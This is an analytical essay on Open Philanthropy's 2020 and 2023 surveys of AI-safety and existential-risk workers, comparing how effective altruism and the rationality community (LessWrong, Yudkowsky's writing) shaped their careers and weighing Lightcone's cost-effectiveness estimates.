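Rose compared his results by eye with those of the 2020 EA Survey and found them broadly similar. The table shows the differences he mentions. The EA Survey's figure for LessWrong is the estimate from the previous section.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Rethink Priorities, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 217, by invitation | 1,912, through open links |
| Subject of the question | EA/EA-adjacent ideas | Effective altruism |
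| Form of the answer | Free text, tagged by Rose | One choice from a list |
| Personal contact | about 26% | 16.3% |
| LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel | somewhat higher | about 8% |
| Podcasts | about 2% | about 7% |
| School or university class | 4% | 2% |

The LessWrong difference may mean that the rationality community is especially good at producing people who work on existential risk, but there are two other explanations that I doubt the survey can rule out.

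The first is the wording, which alone would raise LessWrong's share in Open Philanthropy's survey even if both surveys had reached the same people. Someone who started reading LessWrong in 2010 and heard about effective altruism from a friend in 2013 would choose "friend" in the EA Survey, because its question is about effective altruism. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the same person's first contact would be LessWrong, because much rationalist thought counts as "EA-adjacent".

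The other explanation is that Open Philanthropy's respondents had been involved for longer. LessWrong introduced a larger share of effective altruism's early members than of its later ones, so a sample with few newcomers will contain more people from LessWrong. Podcasts introduced a larger share of later members. Among the EA Survey's respondents who got involved before 2017, 3 per cent had first heard of the movement on a podcast, which is close to Open Philanthropy's 2 per cent. Most of the gap between 2 and 7 per cent comes from people who joined later, many of them in 2020 after hearing Sam Harris.

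The difference for classes is small and less certain. A reader who commented on the results gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of 2.1 to 7.7 per cent for Open Philanthropy's survey and 1.3 to 2.5 per cent for the EA Survey. The intervals overlap slightly, and Rose was unsure how much of the gap was noise.

### Age, year and the delay before anyone noticed

The median respondent first learned about the ideas at 20, and the mean age was a little over 21. Twenty-seven per cent had learned about them by 18, and 9 per cent by 16. Weighting the answers made no substantial difference. In the 2020 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities found a median age of 24 for getting involved in the community, which usually happens some time after hearing of it.

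Open Philanthropy reports that respondents tended to wish they had heard of the ideas sooner. The median answer for the best age to hear of them was about 16, and many said that knowing earlier would have changed what they studied. Only five people wished they had been older. Rose notes that people may misremember how receptive they were as teenagers, or may want to look as though they had always been sympathetic.

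Rose estimated when respondents first met the ideas from their current age and their age at the time, which gives a median year of 2015. This was earlier than Open Philanthropy had intended. It had asked for people who had come to its advisers' notice since mid-2017, because it wanted to know what organisations had been achieving lately. Rose concluded that people often take two to four years after first hearing of the ideas to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them.

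The selection rules probably distort this estimate. Someone who discovered the ideas in 2013 would have qualified if they impressed the advisers in 2018, but usually not if they had done so by 2015. The early joiners in the sample are therefore disproportionately people who took a long time to impress the advisers. The late joiners are disproportionately quick, since anyone who first heard of the ideas in 2018 had to attract attention within two years to be invited. The third criterion also let in people whom the advisers had known for years but had recently come to rate more highly.

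Still, a delay of a few years fits other evidence. A member of the EA Survey team commented that only about a quarter of its most engaged respondents had joined after 2017, as had only a fifth of those working at effective altruist organisations. Rethink Priorities found that engagement in 2020 was higher among people who had joined earlier, levelling out for those who had joined by 2015. Less committed people drifting away must explain some of this, but probably not all of it.

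The survey misses the newest entrants and many of the earliest members, who had become well known before mid-2017. Rose describes his respondents as of "medium recency".

### Why the results cannot separate the two communities

The questionnaire defined "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" as a cluster of ideas about "doing outsized amounts of good" that had developed over the previous 10 to 15 years. Open Philanthropy meant this to include longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the parts of rationalist thought that deal with improving the world, but not older utilitarian writers such as John Stuart Mill. Respondents who had started with something adjacent to effective altruism most often started with rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk, and occasionally with the kind of futurism popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

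The tags only partly separate the two communities in this cluster, because they record where people met the ideas and not which community the ideas belonged to. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel clearly belong to the rationality community, while Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the local effective altruism groups belong to effective altruism. But the friend in a "personal contact" story might have been a keen reader of the Sequences or the president of a university effective altruism society. Assigning all of these cases to one community or the other would change its share by about 26 percentage points.

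The single tag for Wait But Why has the same problem. Some respondents had read its post on superintelligence, which draws on Bostrom and Kurzweil, and others had read its post on careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. Bostrom's own work is also hard to place, since both communities read it.

Rose noticed that some respondents described finding, say, LessWrong and GiveWell separately and only later learning that the two were connected. He went back through the answers and found 13 such cases, or 6 per cent, usually involving rationality and effective altruism or Bostrom and effective altruism. He had not asked about this, so he thinks the true figure is much higher.

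Another part of the questionnaire, where respondents were asked to rate 34 organisations, works and meeting places, allows a cleaner split. Open Philanthropy classified ten of the 34 as rationalist or close to it.

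## Which influences the 2020 respondents credited

Open Philanthropy asked its 217 respondents what had helped them most and where they had first encountered the ideas. It asked the first question in several ways and turned the answers into four measures, which ranked the same influences differently.

All four measures concern whatever raised the respondents' "expected positive impact", meaning how much good they were likely to do. This is broader than what brought them into the field. For example, a researcher who had decided to work on AI risk before she joined OpenAI could fairly credit OpenAI if her colleagues there made her better at the work, although it had nothing to do with her choice of career.

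### How the four measures work

Two of the measures come from open questions near the start of the questionnaire. After writing their origin stories, respondents listed anything that had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. They thought about their teenage years, then about everything since, then about people they had known. Open Philanthropy told them to cast a wide net and not to limit themselves to effective altruism, but to leave out advantages that most of their peers shared, such as going to university. Finally, each of them chose the four factors that had mattered most. (About 20 people who had tested an early version chose five.)

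An item's share of top-factor listings is the number of times it appears among these choices, divided by the total of 867. Rose had to decide which answers referred to the same thing, and he sometimes divided the credit. For example, he split the credit for coaching from 80,000 Hours equally between the organisation and the coach.

For the second measure, Rose read everything each person had written in this part of the questionnaire and noted every item they mentioned, whether or not it was among their top four. This gave him the share of respondents who mentioned each item unprompted. This measure uses far more data than the first, but a passing remark counts as much as a story about a life-changing book.

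The other two measures come from a later part of the questionnaire, which listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism or its neighbours. Respondents chose how each one had affected them, from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot to have positive impact". An item gained 1 impact point for slight help, 3 for ordinary help and 10 for a lot of help, and lost the same amounts for harm. If a respondent chose more than one answer for an item, Rose averaged the values, so a group that had helped someone but also slightly hindered them got (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. An item's share of impact points is its total divided by the total for all items, including any that respondents added themselves.

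After rating the list, respondents named up to three items from it that had done them the most good. An item's share of top-influence listings is its share of all these answers. Like the first measure, this one covers only the largest influences, but respondents had just seen the list, and only 6 per cent of their answers were items they added themselves.

Each measure also has a version that weights respondents by Open Philanthropy's guesses at the altruistic value of their careers. In the invented example below, three respondents rate a workshop and a book.

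| Respondent | Weight | Workshop | Points | Book | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Helped a lot | 10 | Slightly helped | 1 |
| B | 10 | Helped, and slightly hindered | 1 | No significant interaction | 0 |
| C | 80 | Slightly helped | 1 | Helped a lot | 10 |

Without weights, the workshop gets 12 points and the book gets 11, so the workshop has 52 per cent of the total. With weights, the same answers give the workshop 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 + 80 × 1 = 190 points and the book 10 × 1 + 80 × 10 = 810, so the workshop's share drops to 19 per cent.

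The values of 1, 3 and 10 also affect the results, because one person who got a lot of help counts as much as ten who got a little. Open Philanthropy accepts that others might choose different numbers. The penalty for harm made less difference, because respondents rarely reported any. Negative ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the points for all but a few of the 34 items.

### How much of the credit went to the communities

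About 38 per cent of the 867 top factors were either a specific person or an item on Open Philanthropy's list of 34. The other 62 per cent were a mixture of things like medical school, a supportive family and a naturally altruistic temperament. These included the 11 per cent of all listings that were connected to the communities but too general to count under any one item, such as "EA community" or conversations with effective altruists. Open Philanthropy estimates that 45 to 50 per cent of the top factors clearly had to do with EA or EA-adjacent ideas or the people who held them.

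Specific people accounted for about 12 per cent of the listings, which leaves about 26 per cent, or 225 listings, for the 34 items on the funder's list. On average, each respondent gave those items roughly one of their four places.

This doesn't mean that half the respondents came to the field by other routes, because most probably named some factors from inside the communities and some from outside. Someone who named her mother, her doctorate, LessWrong and a friend from LessWrong still came through the rationality community. Half is also likely to be an underestimate of the share of factors unrelated to either community across the whole workforce, because of how Open Philanthropy chose its respondents and because they knew what the survey was about when they answered the open questions.

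### The leading influences

Rose sorted the most successful items into two tiers. The first tier did well on most of the measures and consists of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. The second tier consists of OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and LessWrong, which did as well as the first on some measures or in some versions but worse on others.

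He did not rank the items within each tier or adjust for their size or cost. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because it worried that low scores would damage organisations more than the evidence justified.

The first tier is fairly similar to what the wider movement reported that year. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to the 2020 EA Survey to choose up to three things that had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. Personal contacts came first, with 38.7 per cent, followed by the 80,000 Hours website (37.1), GiveWell (32.1) and EA groups (25.6). 80,000 Hours and the groups therefore ranked high in both samples. GiveWell is in neither of Rose's tiers, presumably because it mostly evaluates global health charities and few of his respondents worked in that field.

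Some of the items did well for reasons that have little to do with recruitment. OpenAI was among them because it employed some of the respondents, who tended to have high weights and to rate their employer highly. It therefore scored much better with weights than without them, and is the clearest real case of the effect in the invented example. Open Philanthropy ran the survey before the departures from OpenAI that led to the founding of Anthropic, and some of the same people might have given different answers a year later.

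CEA got most of its impact points from its conferences, EA Global and EAGx. These usually attract people who already know about effective altruism, so CEA's score probably better reflects how people became more involved than how they first arrived. CFAR's score came partly from its own workshops and partly from its support for the AI risk workshops and summer fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When respondents named one of these joint programmes, Rose split the credit equally between the two organisations, as CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon had recommended.

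Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the others. The results were much flatter, with the highest-scoring items getting about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest and none getting more than 10 per cent of the total. An even split among 34 items would give each just under 3 per cent.

The scoring may explain part of this flatness. No respondent could give an item more than 10 points, however much it had influenced them, so an item could only get far ahead by helping many more people. The funder had also chosen the 34 items because it expected them to matter, which would leave out most of the least successful efforts. The list still seems to have been a good one, because respondents named many other things on the open questions but hardly any came up often. The blog Wait But Why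 was the nearest thing to a surprise, and it was important to only a few people.

Respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 per cent of the credit they assigned to the 34 items, depending on the measure. Books, blogs and other writings got 20 to 30 per cent, and groups, forums and other meeting places got 10 to 20 per cent. When the first measure also includes individuals whom respondents had dealt with directly, the shares are roughly 40 per cent for organisations, 30 for those individuals, 15 for writings and 10 for meeting places.

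According to Rose, respondents gave a few individuals who had mainly offered advice or made introductions about as much credit as whole organisations. He is less sure of this than of the other results because it rests on less data. As with first contacts, credit given to individuals is hard to divide between effective altruism and the rationality community.

### Effective altruist, rationalist or shared

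The ten items in the two tiers can be sorted by the community that runs them or gave rise to them.

| Item | Tier | Community | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | First | Effective altruism | – |
| CEA | First | Effective altruism | – |
| Local and university EA groups | First | Effective altruism | Some members are also rationalists |
| Singer's works | First | Effective altruism | Much of his work is older than the movement |
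| FHI | First | Shared | Backed Overcoming Bias and shared a building with CEA |
| Bostrom's works | First | Shared | Both communities read him |
| Yudkowsky's works | First | Rationality | – |
| CFAR | Second | Rationality | Ran some of its programmes with MIRI |
| LessWrong | Second | Rationality | Counted separately from Yudkowsky's works |
| OpenAI | Second | Neither | Credited mostly as an employer |

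The first tier has four effective altruist items, one rationalist item and two shared ones, FHI and Bostrom. Effective altruism leads by six to one if the shared items count as effective altruist, but only by four to three if they count as rationalist. Bostrom wrote about existential risk before either community had its present name, so it's hard to argue that his readers came through one rather than the other.

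Singer is hard to classify for a different reason. When Rose coded first contacts, he did not count people who had read Singer's older work before they discovered the movement. In the question about influences, though, a respondent who read *Animal Liberation* at fifteen and joined LessWrong at twenty could presumably credit Singer, and it would be odd to treat that as evidence that effective altruism had recruited her.

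Counting items is also a poor way to compare the communities, because the result depends on how Open Philanthropy drew up its list. This is clearest for the rationality community. Open Philanthropy listed LessWrong as two items, one for the site before a new team took over in 2017 and one for the site since. It also asked respondents to separate LessWrong's influence from that of Yudkowsky's Sequences and his other writings.

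Many people read the Sequences on LessWrong. A respondent who had read Yudkowsky's essays there and argued about them in the comments had to divide one experience between two rows of the table, or three if she was still using the site in 2018. This makes LessWrong's influence look smaller than it would if the questionnaire had treated the site and its best-known writings as one item. LessWrong's place in the second tier combines the two periods of the site but does not include Yudkowsky's writings, at least for respondents who followed the instructions.

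Adding the items back together works for shares of impact points or of listings, because each point and each listing belongs to one item. But it doesn't work for the shares of respondents who mentioned an item unprompted, because one respondent could mention several items. If 20 per cent mentioned LessWrong and 20 per cent mentioned Yudkowsky, the share who mentioned at least one of them could be anything from 20 to 40 per cent.

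Even where adding scores is legitimate, the total can be too high. Our respondent from LessWrong might have rated both the site and the writings as having "helped" her, which would give the rationality community 6 points, while a single item covering both would have received 3. She might also have named both among her three top influences. Splitting an item therefore lowers the rank of each part but may raise the sum. Effective altruism's total can rise in the same way, since someone whom 80,000 Hours sent to a university group and then to EA Global could give points to all three.

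The published scores can give only a minimum for what respondents credited to the rationality community, because they leave out any of the ten rationalist items that fell outside the top ten on a measure. Anyone estimating LessWrong's influence from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey also has to decide whether to include Yudkowsky's writings in the total.

### How showing people a list changed their answers

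EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted versions of both unprompted measures, but fourth or seventh on the two prompted measures. Open Philanthropy's own rank differed most between the two kinds of measure. It came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves.

Open Philanthropy recommends mostly ignoring its own position in the ranking. Respondents may have been crediting it for funding other organisations on the list, and they knew that it was running the survey and could see who had written what. The leaders of several other organisations on the list were also somewhat involved in the survey. People at 80,000 Hours, CEA, MIRI, CFAR and FHI gave feedback on the questionnaire, though nothing suggests that they tried to influence the results.

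The funder's own case doesn't explain why the groups moved the other way. Lack of contact doesn't explain it either, because 155 respondents, or 71 per cent, had interacted with a local group. People shown a list may think about whether they like an organisation instead of whether it helped them. That would favour well-known organisations, but might not favour a student group someone had attended five years earlier. A list can also remind people of things that did help them. Open Philanthropy has no clear explanation for why some items did better with prompting and others without, and doesn't claim to know which answers are more accurate.

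Rose closely checked 50 respondents' answers for consistency. About 20 per cent of them had named an item from the list among their top four factors of any kind but, when asked for their top three from the list, preferred an item they had not named among the four. For instance, someone might have named FHI but not CFAR in her top four, then later chosen CFAR over FHI. Her first answer implies that FHI should come ahead of CFAR on the list too. Some inconsistency was to be expected because the form was very long.

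The answers to the open questions are probably less biased but noisier. CEA, CFAR and FHI ranked third, fourth and fifth by unweighted share of top-factor listings, but fewer than 16 people listed each one, less than 2 per cent of the 867 listings. The order could have been different if two or three people had remembered something else.

Open Philanthropy recommends giving the four measures about equal weight. This is reasonable for deciding which organisations to fund, but less useful for estimating what share of people came through each community. The prompted measures only compare the items on the list with one another. If a respondent owed almost everything to a doctoral supervisor who had never heard of effective altruism, and a little to one book on the list, the book would get a point, but the supervisor would get one only if the respondent wrote the name in. Of the four measures,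 only the share of top-factor listings includes influences from outside the communities in its total.

### Local and university groups

Open Philanthropy found that respondents named EA groups as a top factor far more often than anything else on the list. It then scored each group separately. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, most of them at universities or in cities, and a few focused on a particular subject, such as an AI safety reading group. In 10 of the 155 cases, there was too little information to tell which group the person meant. In another eight, Rose raised or lowered the rating because it did not fit the person's other answers.

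| Groups | Share of group impact points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The groups at four universities therefore received about half of the points. They received about four fifths of the points that went to the top 15 universities, or nearly nine tenths with weights. The top 15 excludes the University of California, Berkeley, and adding it would raise the weighted figure in the third row from 61 to 65 per cent.

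Where the respondents studied must explain part of this concentration, but not all of it. Almost as many of them had been undergraduates at MIT as at Oxford or Cambridge, yet the MIT group is not among the four. Rose thought there might be room for groups to achieve much more at places like MIT and Princeton. Another explanation is the age of the groups. Some groups at leading universities started in 2016 or later, while the four had been running for much longer, so they had had more time to produce people the funder's advisers would notice.

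A fair number of the respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them further in. Students who start a group are already interested, so they didn't discover effective altruism at its meetings, though the group may still have made a large difference to them. Some of the points therefore reflect the value of giving keen students a group to run.

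Open Philanthropy excluded from this analysis meetups for readers of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, which were a separate item on the list of 34. The group figures therefore cover only effective altruism, and there is no matching breakdown for the rationality community.

### Negative reactions to rationalist items

Besides asking how each of the 34 items had affected them, Open Philanthropy asked respondents how they felt about it, from very negative to very positive. Rose left out the neutral answers and calculated the percentage of the rest that were positive. If 30 people feel positive about a blog, 10 feel negative and 100 are neutral, the blog scores 75 per cent.

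Many items scored 100 per cent, but the ten rationalist items tended to score lower than the others. Rose did the same calculation for help and harm and found a similar but weaker pattern, since respondents reported harm less often than dislike. So rationalist organisations and writings were more controversial on average, even where respondents also said these had helped them a lot.

Open Philanthropy notes, however, that some rationalist items scored highly, and that one of the low scores may be due to chance because few people had expressed any feeling about that item. The lowest score, 17 per cent, went to an item that was not rationalist. These results, like the rest of the survey's, were not tested for statistical significance.

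Leaving out the neutral answers was also a compromise. The question about feelings had no option for people who had never dealt with an item, and Rose suspected that some of them had chosen "neutral". He could not distinguish them from people who knew an item well but had no strong feelings about it. Excluding neutral answers also means that an item that five people like and 100 find unremarkable gets the same perfect score as one that everyone likes. Rationalist items might look worse simply because more people had an opinion about them.

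Open Philanthropy urged respondents to criticise freely on all the items, even on the basis of a gut feeling. This probably produced franker answers, but it may also have increased the number of complaints, and a negative answer could reflect a weak impression from a single conversation.

In the 2020 EA Survey, respondents most often chose personal contacts and 80,000 Hours as helpful, but also most often blamed them for a negative effect on their involvement, at 13.2 and 9.6 per cent. Rethink Priorities thought this was partly because more people had encountered them. Popularity can't fully explain the negative answers in Rose's data, because Rose's measure is a ratio of positive to negative answers, which doesn't fall just because more people know an item.

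The same EA Survey found that highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to name LessWrong as a negative influence, but this was also true of personal contacts and the EA Forum. Heavily involved people have more chances to have a bad experience anywhere. Since Open Philanthropy's respondents were unusually engaged with effective altruism, some of them may also have been judging the rationality community from a neighbouring community rather than as members. Open Philanthropy's survey doesn't show whether they were. Respondents rated their overall satisfaction with effective altruism at about 7.5 out of 10 on average, but Open Philanthropy told them not to include adjacent communities in their answer.

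The survey covers mostly success stories, so it is also a poor guide to how many people either community put off. The complaints Rose recorded came from people who were only partly put off and so could still appear in the survey.

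## The 2023 follow-up survey and the estimates of LessWrong's influence

Open Philanthropy repeated its invitation-only survey in 2023, and about 350 people answered, up from 217 in 2020. The results have come out in two posts instead of a long report like the one on 2020, and both authors had a stake in them. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024) gave some of the figures in an appeal for $3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, so he was raising money for the organisation he was measuring. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gave other figures. Asya Bergal is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, on the team that funds many of the programmes in her results. "Capacity-building" is the funder's term for bringing people into a field and training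 them.

Rose wrote that the funder had tried to invite many of the people it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, especially those whose important influences might be recent. According to Bergal, the respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. As in 2020, some respondents were not yet doing such work but were likely to do it in future.

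Bergal also says that the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. As in 2020, this probably raised the scores of the programmes that supplied names. The survey would have been more likely to miss someone who read LessWrong for years and then applied directly for a job.

### LessWrong's place in the results

The 2023 survey, like the 2020 survey, had both an open question and a list. In the open question, respondents named the four influences that had mattered most to their career. These could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Later they chose their top four from a long list of named items, whereas respondents in 2020 had chosen up to three. Bergal published the open answers for 329 people, and Habryka published some of the results from the list, rounded to the nearest five.

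| Influence | Named in the open question | Chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) | 125 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 (12%) | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 (4%) | 60 |
| LessWrong, without Yudkowsky | 12 (4%) | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | about 3 (1%) | 15 |

The order is similar to that in 2020. University groups and 80,000 Hours again rank highest, and Yudkowsky's writing again ranks above LessWrong, which hosts much of it. The Center for Applied Rationality and OpenAI, which were in Rose's second tier in 2020, are missing from Bergal's table, although it includes influences named by as few as five people.

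LessWrong's score was more than three times as high when respondents were shown its name as it was in the open question. Some increase was to be expected, because the open question had only four places, which respondents could also fill with parents, partners and doctoral supervisors. But university groups and Yudkowsky's writing hardly gained at all, and 80,000 Hours less than doubled. Lightcone's other work gained more than LessWrong, but from only about three mentions. Open Philanthropy also gained more than LessWrong, but its score is suspect because, as in 2020, respondents knew it was asking.

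LessWrong's share was 4 per cent in the open question and about 12 per cent when people chose from a list. People may remember a book or a group as an event in their lives, but not think of a website they have read every week for years until someone asks about it. Or people who approve of LessWrong may have chosen it from the list whether or not it had changed their careers. The published figures fit either explanation, so LessWrong's share is somewhere between the two percentages.

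The share is larger if Yudkowsky's writing counts as part of LessWrong's influence. In the open question, 37 people named his writing and 12 named the site, so between 11 and 15 per cent of respondents named at least one of the two, depending on how many named both. Adding Scott Alexander's writing, which nine people named, and Lightcone's other work raises the upper limit to about 19 per cent. For the list, counting only Yudkowsky and LessWrong and again assuming 329 respondents, the range is 14 to 26 per cent.

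University groups are harder to assign to a community than in 2020, when Rose asked about effective altruism groups. By 2022 some universities had separate AI safety groups. Bergal says the university and local groups mostly focused on AI safety or effective altruism, and her table does not separate these two kinds. In two of the nine career stories she collected, from Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI, the group was the Harvard AI Safety Team. She warns that she hand-picked the stories to some extent, to illustrate the kind of answers her team sees.

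Two of the other stories begin with the rationality community. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He still expected to go into finance until the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours helped change his mind. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, read the novel and LessWrong at school. He did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. When he ranked his influences, he put his university's effective altruism group first and the novel fourth.

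LessWrong may score lower than effective altruist organisations on questions about what mattered most partly because it reached people like Kidd and Nanda years before they had a career to influence. Habryka thinks a new reader usually spends three or four years meeting people and talking to friends before becoming an active contributor to the site. Over that time, a reader who lives near a university group or goes to a conference will come across other influences to credit.

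Sixty per cent of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among their four influences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in this kind of work, reports the result slightly differently, as over 60 per cent of "several hundred people in the field" citing a specific fieldbuilding project. 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer, and some respondents had yet to enter the field. The other 40 per cent were not all outsiders, since they would presumably include anyone who named only the Sequences and a friend from LessWrong.

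### The cost-effectiveness estimates

Habryka then compared what organisations had achieved with what they had spent. For 2020 he reprinted Open Philanthropy's calculation of cost per point, which divided each organisation's spending by its weighted impact points. A lower cost is better.

| Organisation | Dollars per weighted impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | 46 |
| 80,000 Hours | 88 |
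| CEA and the EA Forum | 223 |
| CFAR | 273 |

SPARC is a summer programme for gifted school students. "LessWrong 2.0" is the site since Habryka's team took it over in 2017.

The dollar figures are meaningful only relative to one another, because Open Philanthropy could have halved every price by doubling everyone's weight. LessWrong's points cost about half as much as those of 80,000 Hours and a sixth as much as CFAR's. Habryka doesn't give the budgets or the years of spending behind these prices, so nobody outside the funder can check them.

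The list of organisations is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one that had ranked below LessWrong and had asked to be left out. LessWrong therefore came second of the six organisations listed, but the survey covered 34 items.

Habryka points out that volunteers do most of the work at SPARC and that its cost excludes the value of their time. The same is true of LessWrong, whose users write the posts and comments without pay. The new team also took over an existing site with Yudkowsky's essays in its archive and thousands of past readers. It had to spend money to revive the site, but it did not have to pay for the essays or the past readership.

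For 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone the counts but no cost estimates, so Habryka made his own. He worked in three steps:

1. He took the number of respondents who had chosen each project from the list among their top four. For Lightcone he added the 40 for LessWrong to the 15 for its other work.
2. He estimated each project's average annual spending from 2020 to early 2023, the period he took the survey to cover. He put 80,000 Hours and the EA Global conferences at $6 million each, university groups at $5 million and Lightcone at $2.3 million.
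3. He divided the mentions by the total spending over the period.

For 80,000 Hours, 125 mentions divided by $6 million a year over three and a quarter years gives 6.4 mentions per million dollars. Lightcone ranked first, with 6.8.

His figures for 80,000 Hours and the conferences imply a period of three and a quarter years, but his figure of 6.8 for Lightcone implies about three and a half. Using three and a quarter years for Lightcone too would raise its figure to 7.4, so the inconsistency made his own organisation look slightly worse. The table below uses three and a quarter years throughout and adds a version based on Bergal's counts from the open question.

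| Project | Estimated spending | Mentions per $1m, Habryka | Recalculated, from the list | Recalculated, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | $7.5m | 6.8 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 80,000 Hours | $19.5m | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| University groups | $16.3m | 5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| EA Global and EAGx | $19.5m | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Using answers to the open question, Lightcone falls from first place to roughly level with the conferences, and university groups come first. Habryka could not have made this comparison from the counts he printed, since Bergal published hers more than a year later. But his result depends on accepting the answers people gave after seeing a list. Even with those answers, Lightcone's lead is small, and it would have tied with 80,000 Hours if it had spent 15 per cent more than he estimated.

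He left out the cost of buying and renovating Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. The omission is fair, because the campus opened too late to have influenced the respondents, but it makes a big difference. Elsewhere in the post he says that Lightcone's spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million in 2023.

Counting Yudkowsky's writing would make an even bigger difference. Habryka left it out because he did not know what budget to assign it. If Lightcone were credited with all 37 people who named that writing in the open question, its score on that question would rise from 2.0 to 7.0, and it would rank first again. Lightcone hosts the essays, but Yudkowsky wrote most of them long before Lightcone existed, so it would be hard to justify giving Lightcone more than a small part of the credit.

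Habryka called the division "an abuse of numbers". He concluded that Lightcone was competitive with the best projects, but that the case for its being the very best was unstable. The calculation leaves out the weights that Open Philanthropy used in 2020, so comparing the two tables does not show that LessWrong's advantage over 80,000 Hours shrank.

### The grantmaker's reply

Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, replied in the comments under Habryka's post. By then Open Philanthropy could no longer make such grants, because the foundation behind it had stopped supporting this kind of work. Rose thought the two surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for researchers, had done a lot for the careers and work of people in AI safety. He said the method of estimating cost-effectiveness broadly made sense to him but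 stressed that it was rough.

He also recommended looking at the absolute numbers, because a project that only a few people mention can get a very good ratio by chance. He thought LessWrong had enough mentions that this wasn't a serious worry. For the question of how people entered the field, only the absolute numbers matter. A free book that brought in three people would be good value for a donor but would account for almost none of the workforce.

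Rose's main reservation as a grantmaker was that the estimates measured average rather than marginal impact. Average impact is everything a project has achieved divided by everything it has spent, but a new donor needs to know what the next dollar would do. Since users produce most of what is on LessWrong, the site might do nearly as well with less money. Rose guessed that its returns diminished more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, and called this "a very made-up number". If an extra dollar at LessWrong did only a third as much, relative to the average dollar, as one at 80,000 Hours, Lightcone's 6.8 would fall to about 2.3, compared with 6.4 for 80,000 Hours.

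Some considerations favoured Lightcone. Habryka had said that his staff were taking large pay cuts and had little slack, and Rose thought that careful design like LessWrong's can improve online discussion. Rose thought it reasonable for readers who shared Lightcone's goals to consider it one of their best options for a donation. He added that he had never felt much affinity with LessWrong and didn't remember using it much when it would have helped him most.

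### Harms that the surveys could not record

Rose also warned that both surveys measure harm poorly, since their respondents were people for whom something had gone well. He accepted that a critic could agree that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would have gone better elsewhere.

Another kind of harm would not show up in the survey even if everyone answered. In a comment on Bergal's post, one reader argued that efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if these count, the efforts have probably done more harm than good. Bergal disagreed, replying that anyone who blames the recruiters for speeding up AI must also credit them for the movement that worries about it, and that without this movement the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them.

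As evidence of LessWrong's reach, Habryka claimed that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, by which he meant OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on LessWrong early on and credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on artificial general intelligence. A reader who thinks those companies made the danger worse would consider that influence harmful, and Habryka himself thinks his wider social circle may have done as much harm as good.

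### Wentworth's guess about 2022

The strongest claim about LessWrong's effect on recruitment comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, in a testimonial in Habryka's post. In April 2022 Yudkowsky had published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", arguing that humanity was very unlikely to survive powerful AI. Wentworth wrote that he "would not be surprised" if most of the people who got into alignment over the following year did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's post. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, who told him they had not realised how bad things looked.

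This is an anecdote, and Wentworth presented it as one. He was also likely to meet an unusual group of newcomers, because he wrote for LessWrong and mentored at MATS. Someone influenced by a LessWrong post was more likely to talk to him than, say, a civil servant who had moved into AI policy.

The 2023 survey is only a weak check. Suppose that a fifth of the 329 respondents, or 66 people, had entered the field in that year. If most of them had entered because of the post and named it, that would be at least 34 people. But only 37 respondents named any of Yudkowsky's writing, which would leave at most three for the Sequences and everything else he has written, and that seems unlikely. However, the survey probably included few people who had started so recently, since Rose found in 2020 that the funder usually takes two to four years to notice newcomers.

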